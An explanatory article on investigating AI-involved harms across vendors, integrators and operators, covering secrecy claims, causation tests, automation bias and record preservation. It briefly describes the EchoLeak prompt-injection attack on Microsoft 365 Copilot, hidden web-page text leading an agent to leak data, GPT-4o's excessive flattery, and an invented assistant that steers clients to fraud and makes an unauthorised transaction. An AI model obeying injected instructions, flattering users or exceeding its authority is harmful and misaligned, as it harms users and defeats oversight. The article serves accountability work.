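# Investigating AI-involved harms when vendors, integrators and governments all claim secrecy

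## What investigators must establish and who holds the evidence

When an AI or automated system may have contributed to a harm, an investigator has to find out what the system did and whether that helped cause the harm. The harm may be a road death, a demand for money that was not owed or a missile strike on the wrong building. Several organisations usually hold the evidence: the company that built the software, the firm that installed it, and the business, government agency or military command that used it. Each has records that the others lack, and each may have a secrecy claim, meaning a legal or practical ground for withholding them.

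A few cases come up repeatedly in work on this problem. In 2018 an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators have examined fatal crashes of Teslas whose drivers were using the company's Autopilot system. Defendants in US criminal cases have asked to see the source code of TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA evidence. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients by unlawfully averaging their income across fortnights. It used data matching and simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. Greggery (2023), who was counsel assisting the royal commission, describes the method in *Justice for Robodebt*. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, and a risk-scoring model selected some of the claims for checking. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran,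 raised the question of what part, if any, AI-assisted targeting played in civilian deaths.

### Who holds what

The *vendor* is the company that builds the AI model or software. The *integrator* is the firm that connects the vendor's product to data, other software and a customer's procedures. The *operator* is the company, agency or military command that uses the system and acts on its output. A department that writes its own matching program is all three. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" for roughly the vendor and the operator.

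| Holder | Records it usually has | What an investigator can learn from them | Common grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Model version, settings and thresholds, training data, internal tests | Which system ran, and whether its design made the error likely | Trade secrecy |
| Integrator | Data feeds, interface design, logs of the surrounding software | What went into the model and what the user saw | Trade secrecy, contract terms |
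| Operator | User actions, instructions to staff, source databases | Who relied on the output, and whether the underlying facts were right | Privilege, cabinet confidentiality, classification, privacy |

Evidence is rarely divided neatly among the parties involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs after an incident involving an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser or a bank account to carry out tasks. Developers and deployers hold most of this evidence: prompts, the model's written reasoning, change logs, and records of each tool call. But the individual user holds some of it, and may be the only person who knows which accounts the agent had permission to open.

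*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show how findings depend on the investigator's access to evidence. A financial advisory firm deploys another company's AI assistant. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The vendor has the model and the examples used to adapt it, and traces the steering to corrupted examples with high confidence. The firm has the prompts, the document store that the assistant consulted and the records of its actions. From these it can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the checks on transactions ran as configured, which supports a finding of medium confidence. An outside regulator starts with little more than the harmful outputs, and by then the vendor has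 updated the model. The regulator can demonstrate the pattern on a substitute model but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the original model or in its inputs.

The evidence that best explains an incident is therefore often the hardest for those first affected to obtain. The example is hypothetical, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their method across a body of real investigations. The example also assumes that the vendor cooperates. In a real dispute, the high-confidence finding would come from the vendor, which perhaps has the most to lose, and no outsider could check it without the same access.

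### What part the system played

A system can have one of four causal roles. It *caused* the harm if its own error was enough to bring it about, as when a hospital pump miscalculates a dose and delivers it before anyone can step in. It *contributed* if its output combined with another failure, as when a fraud score sends a family's file to a caseworker who then misreads a payslip. It may have *failed to prevent* a harm it was meant to stop, like an automatic brake that does not engage when the driver looks away. Or it may have *made no difference*, as when a targeting program marks a building that officers had already decided to strike because of an outdated map.

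Official reporting schemes tend to use coarser categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) framework asks whether an AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. A safeguard that gave no warning fits neither category well. Investigators also need a way to record that an AI system was present but irrelevant, because its presence is easily mistaken for the cause.

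It is just as easy to mistake missing evidence for proof that a factor played no part. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation report terminology* guards against this with a separate category, "other factor that increased risk", which covers factors that probably did not contribute and factors on which the evidence was too thin to decide. A reader therefore cannot conclude that a factor listed there played no part. Investigators choose between the four roles through causal analysis, but the choice always depends on records that somebody holds.

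Operators sometimes dispute a tool's role in a decision in order to withhold the records. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes *Mehrara v. Canada*, a 2024 immigration case about Chinook, a program that displays applicants' details to visa officers. Chinook can show a risk indicator produced by another system, but it is not an algorithm, and the government presented it as a mere interface. The court found the officers' working notes and the risk indicator irrelevant, and the department had been deleting the Chinook spreadsheets daily. The applicant therefore could not test whether the condensed display had shaped the officer's reasoning. The parties disputed whether the tool mattered, and the government's position on that question determined who could see the evidence.

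### Grounds for secrecy

| Claim | Meaning | Whom it protects | Who may overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | Commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret | Vendor or integrator | A court, usually with limits on who sees the material; some safety boards |
| Legal professional privilege | The right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers made for legal advice or litigation | The client, including a government agency | The client can waive it; a court can reject a bad claim; a legislature can cut it back |
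| Public interest immunity | A government's claim that disclosing a document would harm the public interest | The government | A court that reviews the claim |
| Cabinet confidentiality | Secrecy for ministers' collective discussions | Ministers | The government itself, or a court reviewing an immunity claim |
| Classification | A marking that limits information to people with a security clearance and a need to know | The state, its sources and its allies | The classifying agency or its superiors; courts rarely |
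| Privacy | Limits on disclosing personal information | The people in the records | Those people by consent; a court or a statute |

A secrecy claim may protect someone other than the organisation making it. When the *New York Times* sought ChatGPT users' output data in its copyright suit against OpenAI, the company objected, citing its users' privacy. Cen and colleagues observe that OpenAI had itself used such data for training. The objection may still have been sound, since the users had not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read their chats. Other objections are practical, such as that a search would cost too much or that a record no longer exists.

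The strength of a secrecy claim depends a good deal on who is asking for the evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation rules (2021) let it publish a company's confidential commercial information when this is necessary to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its statement of probable cause. It must let the company comment and give at least ten days' notice. A private litigant has no comparable power. The law firm Lander & Rogers advises that Australian royal commissions can obtain cabinet documents that immunity claims usually shield, although the commissions usually respect parliamentary privilege.

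Stevenson, Palihakkara and Rothe (2026) write in *Document production in the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion* that the governing statute has "mostly abrogated" the privilege protecting lawyers' advice. A witness can still be excused from producing a document if the commissioner upholds a claim of privilege. But the commissioner can read the document to decide the claim, and that power may be more useful to an investigator.

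Secrecy claims compound because one holder's evidence often can't be interpreted without another's. Suppose an operator hands over a log in which a program gave an address a score of 71 and an officer approved it eleven seconds later. Investigators need the threshold in the vendor's settings to tell whether 71 was high, and they need the integrator's interface to tell whether the officer saw the number or only a red square on a map. If the vendor keeps the threshold secret, the log is close to useless, even though the operator withheld nothing.

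EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues point out that public advisories describe the attack but omit the information needed to explain why the assistant complied. To work that out, an investigator would need the email, the assistant's intermediate prompts and reasoning, and the documentation of Microsoft's defences.

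Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, trace the wider difficulty to the fact that several organisations, linked by flows of data, jointly produce the result. The whole can be obscure even if none of them is hiding anything. The law can make this worse. Cen and colleagues note that a vendor has stronger protection against compelled disclosure when it is not a party to the lawsuit, which is usually the case when an operator buys its AI instead of building it. They also note that the person requesting a document must explain why it is necessary without having seen the documents that would supply the explanation. With three holders, the requester may face this problem three times, before three different decision-makers.

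### The bodies that investigate

Arrangements differ by country, and the table gives the usual pattern.

| Body | Purpose | Power to compel | Standard of proof | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety board | Find causes and prevent a repeat | Strong: subpoenas, entry, custody of wreckage | Varies; "probable" means 66% or more in Australia | Yes |
| Royal commission | Answer the questions the government sets | Strong: summonses and notices, with criminal penalties | Civil, with extra care for damaging findings | Reports to the Governor-General; the government normally tables the report |
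| Parliamentary inquiry | Hold ministers to account, propose laws | Often strong on paper; enforcement is political | None fixed | Usually, though it may hear evidence in private |
| Regulator | Enforce a particular law | Whatever its statute grants | Set by statute, often civil | Varies |
| Court | Decide rights, liability or guilt | Orders against parties; weaker against outsiders | More likely than not in civil cases; beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones | Judgments usually; settlements seldom |
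| Military inquiry | Inform commanders, support discipline | Orders to its own personnel; little hold on others | Often more likely than not | Usually no general duty |
| Auditor | Check whether public bodies spent money lawfully and well | Access to public records; weaker over private firms | Sufficient and appropriate evidence | Usually, through parliament |

Royal commissions have the most forceful powers to obtain evidence. Under Australia's *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2026 compilation), a commissioner can summon witnesses and demand documents or written statements. Anyone who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison. Even so, Greggery remembers the production of documents to the Robodebt inquiry as "frustratingly complicated and late". Investigators who can compel documents eventually get them, but the documents may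 arrive after the first hearing.

A commission's findings can ruin a career, so it has to be careful about proof. The minister Bill Shorten told parliament, in an exchange published as Alison Byrnes' *Questions Without Notice*, that the Robodebt commissioner had applied the *Briginshaw* standard, which requires extra care before accepting a serious allegation, to findings that could damage a person's reputation. The commission also warned people of likely adverse findings and gave them a chance to respond. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) presented its report to the Governor-General on 7 July 2023, and the government tabled it the same day.

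Regulators have more direct access to the vendor's records. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt AI agents, explains that the EU's AI Act requires a vendor to compile records of its testing and supply them to an authority on a reasoned request. An operator that identifies a serious incident must inform the vendor first and then the authorities. These duties apply to systems that the Act treats as high-risk, and they take effect in stages. The order of notification is awkward for investigators because the company with the most relevant records learns of the problem before any official does. *The Law of Stop* also proposes giving operators access to the vendor's test records, which suggests that they can count on little of that material now.

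None of these bodies both sees all the evidence and makes its findings fully public. A military inquiry may read classified records from the start but never release its conclusions. A court normally gives its reasons in public, but it relies on the parties to request the right documents, and Cen and colleagues found that many AI cases end before trial.

### Safety findings and liability

A safety finding identifies what would have to change to prevent a similar accident. A liability finding assigns legal responsibility, which normally requires both a breached duty and a causal link. The rules of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keep the two separate. Its investigations have no adverse parties and are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Companies that join the fact-finding must send technical staff, who certify on an NTSB form that they do not occupy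 a legal position or represent claimants or insurers.

US law reinforces the separation by barring any part of a board report from a civil action for damages over the accident. In *Olympic Air, Inc. v. Helicopter Tech. Co.*, a federal court struck out both a board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* recounts. The statute, published by GovInfo, also limits litigants' use of discovery to obtain recordings that the board has not made public. Factual information from an investigation may still reach a courtroom, as the party form acknowledges. A bereaved family can therefore use some of the facts but must prove the cause again. The usual defence is that companies speak more freely to investigators whose conclusions nobody can use against them.

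The causal tests differ too. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) calls something a contributing factor if, without it, the accident or *another contributing factor* would probably not have occurred. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* calls this the "link-by-link" approach. Inquiries into responsibility generally test each factor's link to the accident itself.

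For example, suppose a vendor's marketing led a driver to over-trust an automated system, and the driver missed a hazard and crashed. Investigators judge it 70% likely that the driver would not have over-trusted the system without the marketing, and 70% likely that the crash would not have happened without the over-trust. Both links pass the bureau's 66% test, so the marketing is a contributing factor. But if the two judgements are independent, and the marketing could matter only through the driver's trust, the chance that the crash would not have happened without the marketing is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, just short of the civil standard.

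For causes close to the accident, the bureau's test can be stricter than a civil court's. A brake fault with a 60% chance of having been decisive would satisfy the court on causation but fail the bureau's test. Many of a vendor's decisions, such as those about training data, are several causal steps removed from the harm. A safety board may properly name such a decision as a contributing factor even when a court with the same evidence would have to find for the vendor.

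## Framing the causal question

The question "did the AI do it?" is too vague to investigate until the investigator settles which output is at issue, what to compare it with, and which step of the harm needs explaining.

In a hypothetical case, a welfare agency's software flags a family's claim as possible fraud. A caseworker stops the payment, the family falls behind on rent, and the appeal takes seven months. An investigator could examine the effect of the flag, the score behind it, or the one-line reason on the caseworker's screen. They could compare what happened with what would have happened under no software, under the manual checks that the software replaced, or under the same software at the threshold the contract required. Comparing with manual checks tests the agency's decision to automate, while comparing with the contract threshold tests whether somebody set the system up wrongly.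 The investigator also has to choose which step in the events to explain, since the flag may explain why the payment stopped but not why the appeal took seven months.

An answerable version of the causal question would be "Would this caseworker have stopped this payment on 3 March if the screen had shown no flag?" To answer it, the investigator can ask for the caseworker's notes and for records showing how the screen looked that day and how the agency treated similar claims that had no flag.

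### But-for cause and its repairs

That question is based on the ordinary legal test. A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. To test for one, the investigator imagines the same events without that factor and considers whether the harm still follows. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened in that imagined case.

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose the software stops flagged payments automatically, and on the same night a caseworker who never saw the flag enters a stop order over a supposedly missing document. Either the flag or the order would have stopped the payment without the other, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

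In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), the legal scholar Richard Wright built on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré to propose a fix. He counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm. Here the flag and the automatic-stop rule form such a set without the caseworker, and the set is not sufficient without the flag. The flag is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the order.

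Timing complicates Wright's test. Suppose instead that the caseworker stops the payment on Thursday and the software would have stopped it on Friday. Most people would say that the caseworker caused the loss. Yet the flag guaranteed that the payment would end by Friday, so it passes the test if "sufficient" is read purely logically. Wright answers that every step from the flag to the harm must actually have occurred, and the software's stop on Friday never did. Critics object that this assumes the idea of causation that the test was supposed to explain.

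The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with the problem by writing the steps down. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005) they define *actual causation* within a model, where each event is a variable and equations state how the events depend on one another. For the Thursday case:

- C = 1 if the caseworker stops the payment on Thursday.
- F = 1 if the software has flagged the claim.
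- P = 1 if the software stops the payment on Friday, which happens only when F = 1 and C = 0.
- H = 1 if the family loses the payment, which happens when C = 1 or P = 1.

The actual values were C = 1, F = 1, P = 0 and H = 1. Under a simpler version that Halpern published in 2015, a factor is a cause if changing it would have removed the harm while some of the other variables (possibly none) stayed at their actual values. A cause also may not include unnecessary parts. P was 0 because Friday's stop never ran. If P stays at 0 and C changes to 0, H becomes 0, so the caseworker's action is a cause. Changing F to 0 leaves H at 1, because C is still 1, so the flag is not a cause. In the same-night case, the flag and the order are each a cause under the 2005 definition, but they are two parts of one joint cause under the 2015 version.

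The answer depends on the accuracy of the model. An investigator who leaves out P, and writes only that H = 1 when C = 1 or F = 1, treats the Thursday case as identical to the same-night case and makes the flag part of the cause. A log showing that the payment had already stopped when Friday's job ran justifies including P. Without that log, the investigator cannot use any definition of causation to choose between the two models.

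In most cases the but-for test is enough, and the repairs to it are worth using only when there is evidence of a second sufficient cause. A flag that made no difference on Thursday may still belong in a safety report, because the same software could wrongly stop someone else's payment the next week.

### Finding the candidates

These tests assess factors that somebody has already identified. To find those factors, safety engineers use broader methods such as CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson sets out in her *CAST Handbook* (2019). Leveson treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard, so investigators look for inadequate controls instead of a single root cause.

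The work has five steps. First, the investigator assembles the basic facts, including the hazard and the safety constraint that failed, such as "the agency must not stop a valid payment". Second, the investigator draws a diagram of the control structure, showing who could instruct or restrain whom and what information came back. For the welfare agency, it would run from the ministry through managers and caseworkers to the software, with the vendor and the appeals office alongside. Third, the investigator examines each part of the diagram to try to work out why people's actions made sense to them at the time. A caseworker may have believed that a flag meant somebody had already checked the payslips. Fourth, the investigator looks for weaknesses across the whole structure, for instance that news of successful appeals never reached the team that set the threshold. The last step is a programme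 of improvements.

CAST suits cases where the evidence is divided among several parties, because an investigator can draw much of the diagram from contracts, manuals and interviews before the vendor discloses anything. But it doesn't measure how much each factor mattered, and a thorough analysis can implicate nearly everyone. Investigators then have to use the counterfactual tests to sort the candidate causes it produces.

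Ezell and colleagues offer a more specific framework for AI agents, which also draws on the study of human error in aviation. They sort possible causes into three groups and match each group to records.

| Factors | Example of a failure | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|
| *System*: training data, learning methods, standing instructions, and the code connecting the model to its tools | A filter in the connecting code misses a malicious instruction | Standing instructions, logs of the connecting code, system documentation, change logs |
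| *Contextual*: the task, the tools and the information available | A limit on database requests keeps a customer-service agent from seeing an order history, so it gives generic advice | User prompts, outside content the agent read, tool versions, permissions and error messages |
| *Cognitive*: errors in observation, understanding, decision-making or action | A coding agent overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

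Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible faults in behaviour, without assuming that an agent has anything like a human mind. The groups are meant to overlap. When hidden text on a web page gets past a weak filter and leads an agent to leak private data, the page is a contextual factor and the filter is a system factor, and each suggests a different fix.

The model's written reasoning is relevant to all three groups, so it is perhaps the most useful single record. However, the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its answer. Even complete access may leave the cause uncertain. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could only hypothesise that several changes, each apparently beneficial by itself, had combined to cause this.

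### Estimating how often the flag mattered

With enough similar cases, an investigator can estimate a numerical answer to the but-for question. The *probability of necessity*, which Pearl formally defined in 1999, is the probability that a harm which followed an exposure would not have happened without it. In the example below, the exposure is a flag and all the figures are invented.

An agency flags 1,000 benefit claims and wrongly stops 200 of them. Among 1,000 comparable claims without a flag, it wrongly stops 50. Every claim belongs to one of four types:

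- *Always*: the agency wrongly stops it with or without a flag.
- *Flag-caused*: the agency wrongly stops it only if the software flags it.
- *Flag-prevented*: the agency wrongly stops it only if the software does not flag it.
- *Never*: the agency pays it either way.

The wrongful stops among flagged claims are the "always" and "flag-caused" types, which together make up 0.20 of the group. Those among unflagged claims are the "always" and "flag-prevented" types, which make up 0.05. Assume for now that no claim is flag-prevented. The "always" share is then 0.05, and the flag-caused share is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. Among flagged claims that the agency wrongly stopped, the proportion that would have escaped without the flag is:

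(0.20 − 0.05) / 0.20 = 0.75

In other words, 150 of the 200 people would have kept their payments.

The calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that the groups are comparable, so that the flagged claims would have gone wrong at the same 5% rate if nobody had flagged them. This is the weaker assumption in practice, because software flags claims for being unusual. If flagged claimants tend to have irregular earnings, and caseworkers would have wrongly stopped 120 of their 1,000 claims anyway, the answer falls to (0.20 − 0.12) / 0.20 = 0.40, and the flag is no longer the more likely explanation. The best comparison group would come from hiding the flag on a random sample of claims. Few agencies will have done that, so investigators usually have to match claims on income, household and history.

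The other assumption is that a flag never prevents a wrongful stop. It might, if flagged claims go to a senior officer who notices mistakes that a junior would miss. Let *p* be the flag-prevented share. The "always" share becomes 0.05 − *p*, the flag-caused share becomes 0.15 + *p*, and the probability of necessity becomes (0.15 + *p*) / 0.20. Since *p* can't be negative, dropping this assumption turns 0.75 into a lower bound, provided the groups are comparable. The probability reaches 1 when *p* is 0.05. Missing records would widen the range further.

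Even a sound group figure does not settle one person's case. Suppose 80 of the 200 people had a document missing from their file, and these 80 included all 50 who would have lost their payments anyway. The probability that the flag caused the loss is then 30/80, or 37.5%, for someone with a missing document and 100% for the other 120, so the average of 75% is wrong for both groups. A court that applied the civil standard to the average would find for all 200 people, including the 50 the flag did not harm. A court that insisted on individual proof might turn away most of the 150 people the flag did harm. A claimant's own file can show whether a document was missing, which is one reason to seek individual records even where good statistics exist.

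### When a human made the decision

Operators often answer the causal question by pointing out that a person took the final decision. Logically, this defence works only if the person would have decided the same way without the system's output. If a caseworker would have paid a claim had the system not flagged it, the flag is a but-for cause of the stopped payment, and the caseworker's decision is how the flag took effect. Three lawsuits show how differently courts have handled this defence.

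*Mehrara v. Canada*, the immigration case about the Chinook display tool, is the most favourable to the operator. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the officer testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were, and the case notes confirmed that none had appeared on the file. This is good evidence that the indicators made no difference, but it does not show whether the tool's other outputs did, including a condensed view of the application and a menu of ready-made reasons for refusal.

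The judge did not have to resolve that. He set aside the refusal because it ignored the applicants' detailed evidence. A reviewing court assesses the stated reasons, so he did not need the officer's working notes, but an investigator looking for causes would want them. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, find the same approach in other Canadian rulings. In *Raja*, the applicant lost this argument because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to omit anything. In *Khosravi*, the court found the officer's consideration inadequate without finding that Chinook was to blame.

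The applicants' lawyer in *Mehrara* has also suggested, as Cen and colleagues describe, that the tool could deprive applicants of a chance to respond. An officer who doubts an applicant's honesty must contact the applicant, but one who finds the evidence insufficient can refuse without doing so. If ready-made reasons lead officers to cite insufficient evidence, applicants could lose that chance even when the officer would have refused them anyway. Investigators who ask only what caused the refusal would miss this harm.

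In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners allege that the insurer's screening software subjected Black customers' claims to extra scrutiny. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let part of the case proceed in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023). The court required a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal connection between them, and found all three plausible at that early stage. The plaintiffs relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers, which found that the company had asked 64% of Black claimants for additional material, compared with 46% of white claimants. The survey compares customers by race, not by whether software flagged their claims, so adjusters acting on their own prejudices could have produced the same gap.

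State Farm replies that employees handled claims individually and at their own discretion. Cen and colleagues explain that this matters because, under the Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* decision, individual discretion is not enough to sustain a class action. The plaintiffs say that employees treat flagged customers with more suspicion. If so, the software causes harm by influencing how employees use their discretion.

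Testing either account requires knowing which tools were in use. In February 2024 the magistrate judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. He ordered the parties to identify the tools before anything else. Cen and colleagues report that State Farm has acknowledged using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools. In April 2024 the court paused subpoenas to seven outside firms, including the software companies Salesforce and Duck Creek, while it considered an objection from State Farm. In January 2025 it upheld the objection and denied most of the plaintiffs' own request for documents, according to the court's *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025). The plaintiffs may try again with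 the subpoenas. Discovery was still under way in February 2026.

The central issue in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* is the defence that a human made the decision. UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in connection with coverage for nursing care after a hospital stay. Its policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and patients are suing for breach of that promise. If physicians merely approved the program's predictions, the defence may be formally true without showing that UnitedHealth kept its promise.

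UnitedHealth argued that requests about the development of nH Predict rested on a "faulty premise", because the program did not make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), left that dispute for later. It ordered the company to produce documents on how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, but refused access to the source code, data and rules. That division seems about right for this claim, because source code could show how the program reached a prediction but not whether a physician felt free to reject it.

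The order also reaches back to January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict. Records from before the program provide the comparison that a causal question needs. The judge cited a US Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it adopted the program and brought in naviHealth, the firm that ran it. If nothing else had changed, more than half of the later denials would be attributable to the new arrangements by the formula above. But a new contractor, new incentives and new software arrived together, and some of the extra denials may have been correct. Cen and colleagues also mention a publicly reported error rate of about 90% for the program, but the complaint's figure covers only denials that patients appealed. Those patients are a small and self-selected group, so the figure can't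 be applied to denials in general. The court has not decided these points. In September 2026 the District of Minnesota court extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert disclosure to 14 October.

### Whether the review was real

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Recent experiments give some idea of its size. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning,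 against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

The control group saw sound advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. It does not show how the doctors would have done without any advice.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment that included a condition without AI. In it, 528 people chose among job candidates, and the simulated AI recommendations varied in racial bias. With no AI, or an unbiased one, people selected candidates of different races at equal rates. With a biased AI, they chose candidates from the group it favoured up to 90% of the time. The recommendations clearly changed the decisions, although the participants were volunteers in an online task and no real applicants were affected.

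The design of the review can also affect whether people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues randomly varied the conditions under which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions if they had to supply a correction for every suggestion they marked as wrong. A form that requires a written justification only for disagreeing with the software could plausibly have the same effect on a caseworker.

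None of these experiments can show that a particular officer deferred to a particular output. But they make deference plausible enough that an operator should have to produce evidence that the output was reviewed, and the most informative evidence is usually about the reviewers.

An obvious place to start is how often reviewers agree with the system, but a high rate is ambiguous because people ought to agree with an accurate system. The rate becomes informative alongside an error rate: if the system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers overrule it in 1%, they are catching at most a tenth of its errors. Better evidence comes from cases in which the output was demonstrably wrong, including any test cases with deliberate mistakes that the operator slipped into the queue.

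Activity logs can show whether the reviewer opened the underlying file, how long it stayed open, and whether they recorded a view before seeing the output. Short review times may only mean that the cases were simple, so investigators should compare them with times for similar cases from before the system was in use. Identical wording across hundreds of decisions is some evidence that reviewers did not assess each case themselves, though in *Safarian*, another of the rulings that Karas and Asadi discuss, the court accepted that standard wording is not improper in itself.

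Management records show whether reviewers were free to disagree with the program. The *Lokken* order covers training materials, the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, and documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who made care recommendations. If a company marked down employees for departing from a prediction, their signatures are weak evidence of independent judgement. The claim that a human decided is much more credible if reviewers regularly overruled the program, gave reasons specific to the patient and suffered no penalty.

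## Learning of the harm and preserving the records

An investigator can test a causal claim only with records that still exist, and some records last only days or weeks. So somebody first has to notice the harm and get the companies and agencies involved to stop deleting records.

The people who notice a harm are often outsiders or ordinary users. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. They add that vendors and operators may be unable to detect thinly spread harms. An operator might first learn of a fault that slightly underpays thousands of people from a complaint or a news story, and until then it has no particular reason to keep its logs.

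### Why the first days matter

Companies delete logs on a schedule, both to reduce storage costs and because logs full of personal information are a privacy risk. A log with a 30-day limit may be gone before a benefit claimant gets a reply to a first letter of complaint. The EU's AI Act will require vendors and operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the Australian and Dutch benefit scandals took years to surface.

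Vendors also update and retire models. Many AI systems are hosted, meaning they run on the vendor's computers and the customer reaches them over the internet. A person harmed by a hosted system has no copy to examine, and the vendor may change the only copy in a routine update.

A model's behaviour can change even when its name does not. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its standing instructions. An investigator who had secured the model but not that day's instructions probably could not have reproduced the fault.

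### What to preserve first

The list below adapts Ezell and colleagues' advice on what companies should retain for AI agents to cover simpler systems too. It runs roughly from most to least urgent.

| Record | Why it is at risk | Who can preserve it | How to check that it is unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings, including standing instructions and thresholds | The vendor can replace a hosted model overnight | Vendor; an operator can save any version number that comes with each answer | The vendor freezes a copy and lodges its hash with an outsider; the investigator reruns saved prompts |
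| Prompts and outputs | Logs expire, and users delete chats | Vendor and operator; the user, by export or screenshot | Compare the user's copy with the vendor's |
| Tool calls | Detailed logs are bulky, so companies may keep them only briefly | Operator or integrator; the outside service that the agent contacted | Match the records at the two ends of each call |
| Interface state, meaning what the user saw | Screens refresh, and updates change the layout | Integrator and operator; the user, by screenshot | Rebuild the screen from saved software and compare it with a dated screenshot |
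| Input data as it stood | New values overwrite old ones | Operator, and any agency that supplied the data | Compare a dated backup with the supplier's own copy |
| User actions | Audit logs expire, and staff leave | Operator | Compare the audit log with emails, phone records and interviews |
| Change history | It usually survives longest, though staff can rewrite it | Vendor and integrator | Compare it with release notes, invoices and older copies |

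A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. If someone changes one entry in a log, such as a score from 71 to 17, the hash will be completely different. Whoever edits the log can also calculate a new hash, so the original hash is useful only if somebody independent has held it since the day of collection. A timestamping service can do this by signing the hash with the date and time, without needing access to the file.

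This makes hashes well suited to disputes over secrecy. A vendor can submit the hash of a model on the first day and keep the model to itself while a court decides who may inspect it. If the court orders access a year later, the investigator can check that the vendor has produced the same file. But a hash cannot show that a log was accurate to begin with, so a log that somebody altered before hashing it will pass every later check.

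Independent copies help with that problem. If an agent made a bank transfer, the bank has its own record of the request, which a vendor could not alter even if it edited the agent's log. Comparing copies also exposes clock errors, which can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose an officer approved an address eleven seconds after a program scored it, but the clock that recorded the score ran fifteen seconds fast. The logs would then show the officer approving the address four seconds before the program scored it.

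Rerunning saved prompts is a weaker check. A language model's output is usually partly random, so even the right model may give a different answer the second time. The investigator has to run the prompt many times and count how often the harmful answer appears.

On the first day, someone without legal powers can, for example, export chats, take dated screenshots and leave any device switched off. The next step is to send the vendor, the integrator and the operator a letter that names the accounts, dates and records at issue and asks each of them to suspend routine deletion. US courts expect a party to keep relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, and the letter makes it hard for recipients to claim later that they didn't anticipate one. The letter should also ask each recipient to state in writing which records it has and which it has already lost.

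A narrow request, such as one for a single account's records over two weeks, is easier to defend because it exposes far fewer bystanders than a demand for everything. Sidhu and colleagues point out that logging users' data raises privacy concerns even when a company replaces names with codes.

### What companies must report

Officials sometimes learn of a harm because the law requires a company to report it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require this of developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, which both laws define by the computing power used in training. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for.

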